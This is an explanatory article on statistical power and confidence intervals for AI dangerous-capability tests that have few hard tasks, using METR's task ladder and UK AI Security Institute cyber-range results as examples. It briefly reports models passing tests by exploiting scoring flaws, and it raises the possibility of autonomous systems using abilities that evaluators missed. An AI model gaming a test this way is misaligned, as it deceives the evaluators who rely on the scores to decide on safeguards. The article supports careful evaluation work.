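# Statistical power when an AI capability test has only a few tasks at its hardest level

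## What a test at the hardest level claims, and why it rests on few tasks

AI developers and independent evaluators test new models for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or running AI research without human help. The evaluator gives a model a task, a set of tools and a budget, lets it work, and scores the outcome. Many of these tests are capability ladders, which are sets of tasks arranged in levels of rising difficulty. The hardest level, or top rung, usually has the fewest tasks, even though success there would do the most to change a decision about the model. An evaluator may have to reach a verdict from five or ten tasks with a few attempts at each, where an attempt is one independent run that ends in success or failure. The evaluator can use statistical methods to work out which conclusions such a small test supports and how often it will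 lead to a wrong verdict, but these methods can't replace the missing tasks.

### A ladder from minutes to months

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out a ladder of this kind in an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful projects on its own. METR sorted the tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, by how long they take a person. Tasks on each level take about four times as long as those on the level below. Level 0 has questions and small coding jobs that take one to four minutes. Level 3 tasks take one to four hours and include making a phishing site with a plausible domain, a login page and an email. Level 6, the highest, has tasks that take 64 to 256 hours. Its example task is to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one controller.

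People care about the hardest level because decisions depend on the results. In METR's scheme, test results help determine whether a developer may hold a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, which a thief could copy), use the model internally, deploy it, or build a stronger successor. A model that can run a month-long attack unaided needs much stronger security than one that gets stuck after an hour.

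The protocol also offers a single score across all levels, but its worked examples give a good reason to look at the hardest level separately. The evaluator averages the success rates of the tasks within each level, adds the level averages to get L, and converts L into hours as 4^L / 60. One hypothetical model solves 70% of day-long tasks and nothing longer, and scores 8.2 hours. Another is less reliable on short tasks but solves 20% of the month-long ones, and scores 2.8 hours. The second model is the greater concern for anyone worried about the worm, despite its lower score.

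### Why there are so few hard tasks

METR's suite for measuring time horizons has few tasks at its hardest level. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which evaluators expect a model to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Version 1.1 of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, was released in January 2026 with 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, so the other 26 have estimated times. The previous version had 14 such long tasks, 6 of them with measured times. Estimates are far less common in the suite as a whole. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all the tasks rely on an expert's value. Since May 2026, METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above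 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Where human time defines the levels, the missing human times can also put tasks at the wrong level, because a missing time may be badly guessed. The hardest level has so few tasks that one or two misplaced tasks change what it measures.

To time how long people take on a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. Failed attempts yield no usable time. Nguyen and Fithian say the usual number is about four human attempts per task. Four attempts take eight minutes in total for a two-minute task, but 512 hours, or nearly thirteen working weeks, for a 128-hour task, the typical length on level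 6 of the ladder above.

METR staff say that the human times in two of the suite's three sources took several researcher-years to collect, and that the set is still incomplete. They expect tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time, and also less valid as measures, in part because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. They say that money alone does not fix this. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of long coding tasks called MirrorCode, but it turned out to be unlike the tasks already in the suite, and models were solving a good part of it before the work was finished.

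Legal and ethical restrictions, computing costs and the need for human oversight also make dangerous skills hard to test, according to METR's protocol. Evaluators can't release a worm on the open internet to see whether it spreads, so someone has to build a network for it. Under the protocol, the computing budget for an attempt should be at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, one attempt at a 128-hour task could use $25,600. Six attempts, the number METR launches per task in its time-horizon runs, could use about $154,000. METR wanted the whole protocol to fit a budget of a few million dollars, and ten such tasks could use about $1.5 million of that.

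As models kept improving, even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by METR's February 2026 progress report. The strongest models solved so much of it that their results barely distinguished them. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, declined in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* to take the newest time-horizon figure literally, because there were so few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

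These counts are from the January 2026 suite and are no longer current. METR published an update in November 2026 as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

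### Can do it once, does it often, cannot do it

Suppose a model makes twelve attempts at the hardest level and succeeds once. How much the evaluator can learn from this result depends on the claim being tested.

If the claim is that the model can do the task at all, one success is enough to prove it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. The evaluator still has to check that the success was genuine. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the tasks METR changed or dropped for version 1.1 included some that made this easy. For some threats, it only matters whether the model can succeed at all, since an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success needs only one.

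A crossing claim needs more evidence. It is the claim that the model's success probability on the top rung is at or above a threshold the evaluator fixed beforehand, say 20%. Success probability is the chance that a given model, with given tools and budget, succeeds in one attempt; for a whole level, it is the average over the level's tasks. One success in twelve attempts is poor evidence about this rate. If every attempt had the same chance, a model with a success probability of 1% would get exactly one success about 11% of the time, and a model with a success probability of 30% would do so about 7% of the time. To support a crossing claim, the evaluator needs enough successes, spread over enough different tasks, to rule out rates below the threshold.

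A ceiling claim is the claim that the success probability is below the threshold. It needs a threshold because no finite run of failures can establish a probability of zero, which is what the common phrasing "the model cannot do this" literally means. It also needs many failures and a reason, beyond the attempts themselves, to think that the model was performing at its best.

The standard example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then ran the same model in a different scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and structures its work. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities with a single attempt and all of them with several. Even ten thousand more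 attempts in the original set-up would only have measured the 5% rate more precisely.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way of telling whether elicitation has succeeded. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, budget or fine-tuning. Their argument seems right for claims about everything a model could ever do, but enough failures can still support the narrower claim that this model, with these tools and this budget, succeeds less than 20% of the time. Getting from the narrow claim to the broad one requires judgement about elicitation. A usable question from METR's protocol is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. Barnett and Thiergart allow that for misuse by people, evaluators need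 only be better at elicitation than the likely attackers, though they doubt that current evaluations meet even that standard. They see no such limit for an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

Evaluators' wording reflects the difference. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) stated without a hedge that it believed the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on strong performance on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR wrote that it was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely.

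### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

Crossing and ceiling claims also leave open which tasks they cover. An evaluator with five tasks at the hardest level may want to know how the model does on those five, or on the wider class of tasks they represent.

Nguyen and Fithian's framework makes the difference exact. They treat each task in a suite as a draw from some distribution of possible tasks, D. For a given model, task i has its own success probability p_i, and repeated attempts at that task are independent draws with that probability. For a test with n tasks, this gives two averages:

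- over the tasks in the test: (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n
- over the class: E[p_i], the expected value of p_i for a task drawn at random from D

With enough attempts at each task, the evaluator can estimate the test average as precisely as they like. But extra attempts don't change the gap between the test average and the class average, which only more tasks will tend to close.

The gap can be large, because models tend to succeed reliably on some tasks and consistently fail others of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a simplified case, a model always solves a third of the tasks in a class and never solves the others. If five tasks are drawn at random from that class, the chance that the model can solve none of them is (2/3)^5, or about 13%.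 The evaluator then sees only failures, however many attempts the model gets at each task, even though its average success rate across the class is 33%.

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know how a model performs on the tasks in the test. For example, a bank may only want to know whether a model can break into the bank's systems. But a decision about releasing a model nearly always depends on how it performs on the wider class of tasks, since attackers will not limit themselves to the evaluator's five.

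A claim about the class, however, assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of it, and evaluators rarely choose tasks at random. They build the ones they can. When METR enlarged its suite, it thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Its estimate of the pace of progress shifted somewhat as a result. METR concluded that evaluators should define the distribution of tasks they want to measure. The tasks are also not all independent. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks, and results within a family tend to be correlated.

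Generalizing from test tasks to real tasks is harder to defend than generalizing to more tasks of the same kind. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks are not drawn from it. Test results can overstate or understate how well a model would do on real tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean, self-contained ones, while Barnett and Thiergart warn that a real setting may allow approaches the evaluators never tried. A claim about "self-contained software tasks of 64 to 256 hours with automatic scoring" is therefore safer than one about "month-long projects".

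### False alarms and missed crossings

The evaluator needs a rule for turning results into a verdict, such as "raise the alarm if at least two attempts succeed". A false alarm is a verdict that the model has crossed the threshold when its success probability is below it. A missed crossing is a verdict that the model is below the threshold when its success probability is at or above it. Power is the chance that the test detects a real crossing of a stated size, so a test with 66% power against a given crossing will miss it 34% of the time.

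In this example, the hardest level has five tasks drawn at random from their class, each model gets one attempt at each task, and the threshold is a 20% success probability. One model has a success probability of 10%, safely below the threshold, and another has 40%, well above it. The binomial distribution gives the error rates for three possible rules.

| Successes needed to raise the alarm | False alarm (true rate 10%) | Missed crossing (true rate 40%) | Power (true rate 40%) |
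|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 41% | 8% | 92% |
| 2 or more | 8% | 34% | 66% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 68% | 32% |

Choosing the alarm rule trades one error for the other. Reducing both requires more evidence. With twenty tasks and an alarm at five successes, the false alarm rate is 4% and the missed crossing rate is 5%. These rates also depend on how far the model is from the threshold. A model at 19%, just below the threshold, would set off the one-success alarm 65% of the time.

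In safety testing, the two errors have different consequences. After a missed crossing, a developer may release a model, or leave its weights lightly guarded, without the precautions that its abilities call for. Nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen. A false alarm causes delay and expense. METR's protocol limits these by proposing that developers usually respond to an alarm by pausing to build better, more targeted tests before paying for expensive safeguards against a risk that may not exist. For the same reason, METR advises setting the initial thresholds very conservatively.

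False alarms still cause problems. METR also points out that a developer whose model has set off an alarm will be under heavy pressure to design follow-up tests that give the answer it wants. If nearly every model set off the alarm, such retesting would become routine, and the commitment behind the threshold would soon mean little.

A missed crossing and a false alarm do different amounts of harm, which affects who should have the burden of proof. In much of science, researchers limit the false alarm rate to 5% and accept whatever power is left. With the five tasks above, keeping false alarms under 5% even for a model just below the threshold would mean requiring at least four successes. The model with a true rate of 40% would get that many only 9% of the time. If a developer treated "no significant evidence of a crossing" as a pass, that model would pass about nine times in ten.

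METR's protocol puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a safety argument depends on 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions) still includes the threshold, the developer must either gather more runs or treat the model as having crossed it. Five tasks with one attempt each can't show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 20%, even if it fails all five, because a model with a success rate of exactly 20% would do the same about a third of the time.

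## Putting an interval around a few successes and failures

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, publishes small counts of this kind. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help. Each range is one long task, and the institute typically gives a model about ten attempts at it.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completion of "The Last Ones", a cyber range that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts but did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer saved version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10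 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although The Decoder had earlier reported the institute's count as 2 of 10.

By December, neither of these ranges was the hardest level any more. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range that two OpenAI models solved in every completed run and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

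All of these are counts of full completions, so an attempt that gets most of the way through a range counts as a failure.

### Where the textbook formula breaks down

Most published error bars rest on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. With s successes in n attempts, and an observed rate p̂ = s/n, the 95% interval is:

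p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 95% Wald interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 2% to 58%, which looks reasonable. For 0 of 10, the quantity under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures had proved that the model can never succeed. For the same reason, 12 of 12 gives 100% to 100%. With one or two successes in ten, the lower limit is negative.

Results of 0 of 10 are common on very hard tasks. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains that model's true rate only 65% of the time.

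The bootstrap, another popular method, has the same problem. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the observed results are ten failures, every new sample is also ten failures, so the interval has zero width.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes straight from the binomial distribution. Its two limits are:

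- lower limit: the success probability at which a model would get s or more successes 2.5% of the time (zero if s = 0)
- upper limit: the success probability at which a model would get s or fewer successes 2.5% of the time (one if s = n)

For 0 of 10, the upper limit is the success rate p that solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which is 31%. For other results, with s successes in n tasks, software computes the limits from the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(s, n − s + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(s + 1, n − s).

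Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but changes where the spread comes from. The textbook formula calculates the spread from the observed rate, which is why it vanishes at zero. Wilson's method calculates it from each candidate value of p, and keeps every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Solving that for p gives:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

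For s successes in n trials, the midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is (s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), roughly the success rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

A Bayesian interval needs a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about the success probability before the test. In the Beta-Binomial model the prior is Beta(a, b), and after s successes in n attempts the updated distribution is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution, so, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The 95% in a confidence interval is instead how often the method produces intervals that contain the true rate, though people often read it as the probability for a single interval.

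| Result | Textbook normal | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–31% | 0–28% | 0.2–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 7–65% | 11–60% | 11–61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 26–88% | 31–83% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100–100% | 74–100% | 76–100% | 75–100% |

Apart from the textbook formula, the methods differ by a few percentage points, which is small compared with the width of the intervals. After 3 completions in 10 attempts, the model's rate on The Last Ones could be anywhere from one in twelve to three in five. If the threshold for a crossing claim on this range were 20%, 6 completions in 10 would support the claim by any of these methods, and 3 in 10 would not. A result of 0 in 10 would not support a ceiling claim at 20% either.

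Before calculating an interval, the evaluator must decide which runs count as attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. If the fault had nothing to do with what the model was doing, it is right to leave the run out, and the exact interval for 11 successes in 11 attempts is 72% to 100%. If the model had caused the crash, the run would count as a failure, and the interval for 11 of 12 would be 62% to 100%, so a single disputed run can move a limit by ten points at these sample sizes.

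### Ten failures and the rule of three

For a ceiling claim only the upper limit matters. The evaluator can then put the whole 5% error on that side, instead of 2.5% on each. With no successes, the exact one-sided bound is the p at which a model would fail every attempt 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is very nearly 0.05, so np is about 3 at the bound.

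| Attempts, all failed | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

The shortcut always overestimates the upper bound, and with five or ten attempts the error is large enough that the exact formula is worth using. The shortcut also gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds. For twelve successes in twelve attempts, that bound is about 1 − 3/12, or 75%, compared with an exact figure of 78%.

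The one-sided upper bound for 0 of 10 is 26%, and the two-sided upper limit is 31%. With a threshold of 30%, the evaluator could make the ceiling claim using the one-sided bound but not the two-sided limit. Both are legitimate, but the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to pick whichever gives the answer they want.

### What simulated tests show

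Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the fullest comparison of these methods for AI tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem). They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions so that the true success rate would be known. For each size, they drew 100 true rates, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and generated 200 tests at each rate. They repeated this five times and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate.

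Normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than their stated confidence level. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every sample size. The exact interval contained the true rate more often than its stated level required, and was wider as a result.

For ten attempts, a direct calculation from the binomial distribution shows how large the differences are:

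| Method (nominal 95%) | Coverage, averaged over all true rates | Coverage at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 77% | 65% |
| Exact | 98% | 99% |
| Wilson | 95% | 93% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 95% | 93% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score, and provide a few lines of Python for each. They say the normal interval is fine when a benchmark has thousands of questions. They don't give a minimum sample size for using it, because that depends on the case, and the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are just as easy to use and do no worse on large samples.

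With so few tasks, the case against the normal interval is overwhelming, but the case against the exact interval is weaker. Average coverage is a sensible standard for someone who publishes many scores across many benchmarks, because the errors even out. An evaluator judging a single dangerous capability doesn't know which true rate applies, and may want coverage guaranteed at every possible rate. Only the exact interval offers that. With ten attempts, the Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 83% for true rates just under 2%, because a single success gives an interval that starts above the true rate.

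The difference between the Wilson and exact methods matters more for a ceiling claim. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 21% with Wilson and 26% with the exact method. A model with a true success rate of 22% fails all ten attempts about 8% of the time, and the Wilson bound would then wrongly put its rate below 21%. The exact method keeps the chance of this kind of error to 5% or less. Since a wrong ceiling claim is a missed crossing, the exact bound seems the right choice there, despite the wider interval. Wilson or Bayesian intervals are a good default for tracking progress from one model to the next.

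The Bayesian method's average coverage had to be 95% because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also kept the uniform prior while testing cases where the model was likely to do well or badly. In those cases, Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as the normal interval's, but that is a weak standard.

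For 0 successes out of 10, the Bayesian interval starts at 0.2%, because the middle 95% of the updated distribution leaves out the lowest 2.5%. The interval therefore excludes the possibility that the model can't do the task at all. It is better to run the interval from zero to the 95th percentile, which is 24%.

### How much the prior matters at ten attempts

A uniform prior is a fairly bold assumption at the hardest level, because it gives an 80% probability, before any test, that the model's success rate is above 20%. An evaluator who knew in April that no earlier model had finished The Last Ones might reasonably have started with a more sceptical prior, such as Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and carries about as much weight as ten attempts.

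| Result | Prior | 95% interval | Probability that the rate is 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 11–61% | 84% |
| 3 of 10 | Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 6–40% | 46% |
| 0 of 10 | Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.2–28% | 9% |
| 0 of 10 | Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 0.1–18% | 1% |

Two evaluators with different priors could see the same 3 successes in 10 attempts and disagree about whether the success rate had probably crossed 20%. With 30 successes in 100, the two priors give intervals of 22–40% and 20–37%, and the disagreement nearly disappears.

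In the last row, the sceptical evaluator ends up 99% sure that the model is below the threshold, but was already 87% sure before the first attempt. A developer who wanted that conclusion could get most of the confidence by choosing a sceptical prior.

Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors because the information needed for an informative prior is usually unavailable or unreliable, and the choice is open to dispute. But a prior based on real knowledge about a model can tighten the interval, which is useful when each attempt costs thousands of dollars. A fair compromise is to fix the priors in advance, report the result under at least two of them, and treat a verdict that changes with the prior as undecided. Even two priors meant to be neutral give slightly different results at this sample size. For 0 of 10, the upper limit is 28% under the uniform prior and 22% under Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½,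 ½), a common alternative.

### Comparing two results

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the first finished it in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if both checkpoints had the same success rate, given their combined total of 9 completions. Those 9 completions can be distributed among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, all equally likely if the rates are the same. In 62,120 of them, the split between the checkpoints is at least as uneven as 6 to 3 in either direction, so the p-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37.

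Two identical models would therefore show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. With the older checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05, since 8 of 10 gives 0.07.

However, a p-value of 0.37 isn't evidence that the checkpoints are equal. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison because Fisher's test, like the exact interval, is conservative. With uniform priors, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate on The Last Ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points worse to 60 points better. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably better on this range, but ten attempts each are too few to tell whether the improvement is large or absent.

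The Cooling Tower results add some evidence. The institute's April post does not give the number of failed attempts on that range, but if it was ten, as on The Last Ones, then comparing 0 of 10 with 3 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.21. On the same assumption, an exact test that compares the checkpoints within each range and then combines the results gives about 0.07. This is stronger evidence than either range provides alone, because both results point in the same direction. No test is needed to show that the newer checkpoint can finish Cooling Tower, because it did so three times.

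Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers would, is no substitute for the test. Suppose one model fails all five of its attempts and another succeeds in all five. The exact 95% intervals are 0–52% and 48–100%, which overlap. But of the 252 ways to distribute five successes among ten attempts, only 2 give all five to one model, so Fisher's p is 0.008. Each interval allows for bad luck in its own sample, but for the two models to have the same success rate, both samples would have to be unlucky at once, in opposite directions. If two exact 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, but if they do, the evaluator still has to run the test.

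A few attempts are enough to detect a large enough difference, but smaller differences need far larger samples. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, the p-value would be 0.011.

### One range is one task

Each of these intervals describes one model's success probability on one range, with the tools and budget it had. The AI Security Institute capped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. The 7–65% interval for the first checkpoint therefore applies only to its success rate at that budget, and the true rate may be higher with a larger one.

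The interval also doesn't cover other networks, because ten attempts at The Last Ones test only one task. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models, again using ten runs per model on The Last Ones. The institute treated this comparison as weaker evidence than the results from its 70 short tasks because it had so few ranges.

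A range may also not measure the skill its label suggests. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking operational technology. Even an accurate count of 0 successes in 10 attempts would not have supported an upper limit on the checkpoint's ability to attack industrial systems.

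The same caution applies to a perfect score. Thesis9 reports that on Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and no security team was watching the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's interval of 74–100% describes its performance only on that network with that error in place.

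## Dividing a budget between more tasks and more attempts

An evaluator with a budget of thirty runs could make thirty attempts at one task, six attempts at each of five tasks, or one attempt at each of thirty tasks. Each plan yields thirty results, but plans that cover more tasks usually give better evidence about the class of tasks. A model that has failed a task five times will probably fail it again, so the evaluator usually learns less from a sixth attempt than from a first attempt at a new task.

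### The variance of an average over tasks and attempts

As before, task i has success probability p_i, and attempts at it are independent. The evaluator draws T tasks from the class, makes n attempts at each, and averages the success rates. Two quantities determine how far this average is likely to fall from the class average:

- the between-task variance, σ_b² = Var(p_i), which measures how much success probabilities differ from task to task
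- the average within-task variance, σ_w² = E[p_i(1 − p_i)], which measures how much single attempts at the same task vary

For one task with a known p_i, the observed success rate over n attempts has mean p_i and variance p_i(1 − p_i)/n. The law of total variance adds the variance of that mean across tasks, σ_b², to the average of that variance, σ_w²/n. Averaging over T independent tasks then divides the sum by T:

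Var(average) = σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(T·n)

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding attempts shrinks only the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. Making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Using six times as many tasks, with one attempt each, would cut it by five-sixths.

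If the total number of runs is fixed, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them, so the best plan uses as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculate that with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. METR (2026) also got tighter estimates, especially for the strongest models, when it added tasks to its suite.

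Miller advises against reducing within-task noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In a true-or-false version of the example above, a temperature of zero turns every success probability into 0 or 1. This removes the within-task variance but raises the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged. Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior of the model being tested.

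### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

A single attempt at a randomly drawn task has variance σ_b² + σ_w², which equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the class average. The intraclass correlation is the share of this variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

If every task has the same success probability, ρ is 0. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, ρ is 1. Putting ρ into the variance formula gives:

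Var(average) = [μ(1 − μ)/(T·n)] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance of an average of T·n independent results. The second, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the design effect, a term from survey sampling for how much the grouping of results inflates the variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would carry as much information:

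effective sample size = T·n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = T / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size approaches its upper limit, T/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, five tasks can't provide more information than ten independent results, however many attempts are made.

An evaluator who pools all the runs and treats them as independent will therefore report an interval that is too narrow for a claim about the class. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, again with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a pooled standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a correct one of 7.3. When they increased the attempts to 100 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the correct one was still limited by having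 only 20 tasks.

### What thirty runs of GPT-5 would be worth

METR's GPT-5 results for tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours are a realistic example. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not give success rates for the mixed tasks, so the calculation here assumes 0.5 for each.

If a third of the tasks in a class have a success probability of 1, a third 0 and a third 0.5, the class average is 0.5. The between-task variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 1/6, and the average within-task variance is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 1/12, so ρ is about 0.67. For five tasks with six attempts each, the design effect is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.67, or about 4.3, so the thirty runs are worth about seven independent results. More attempts at the same five tasks can't raise that number above 7.5.

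| Tasks | Attempts at each | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.5 | 41 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 10 | 3 | 12.9 | 14 |
| 15 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9 |

Suppose the model succeeds in 15 of the 30 runs on five tasks. The Wilson interval for 15 of 30 is 33% to 67%, which would support a claim that the model crosses a 30% threshold. With the effective sample size of 6.9 in place of 30, the interval widens to 20% to 80%, which does not support the claim. This calculation treats ρ as known, so an evaluator who had to estimate the spread between tasks from the same five tasks would need a still wider interval.

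The assumed 0.5 favours repeated attempts more than any other value would, because it makes the mixed tasks as noisy as possible. If their success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ would be 0.78 and the thirty runs would be worth about six results. However, a model with a 90% chance of solving a task would succeed in all six of METR's usual runs 53% of the time. GPT-5's chance of solving some of the tasks it "always" solved is therefore probably below 100%, which would make the true ρ a little lower.

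When every run fails, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the results. Pooling thirty failures gives a one-sided upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate. But a model that always solves 45% of the tasks in the class and never solves the others would have a 5% chance of failing all five sampled tasks, however many attempts it got. Without outside evidence about ρ, thirty failures on five tasks therefore support the same 45% upper bound as one failure on each task.

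### Measured values of ρ

Published values of ρ vary widely. The effective sample sizes in this table follow from the formula above, and ρ for the computer-use tasks follows from the published counts of successes.

| Test and model | Tasks × attempts | ρ | Runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems, median model | 99 × 5 | 0.74 | 495 | 125 |
| Computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 50 × 5 | 0.93 | 250 | 53 |
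| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 26 × 64 | 0.30 | 1,664 | 83 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 26 × 64 | 0.63 | 1,664 | 41 |

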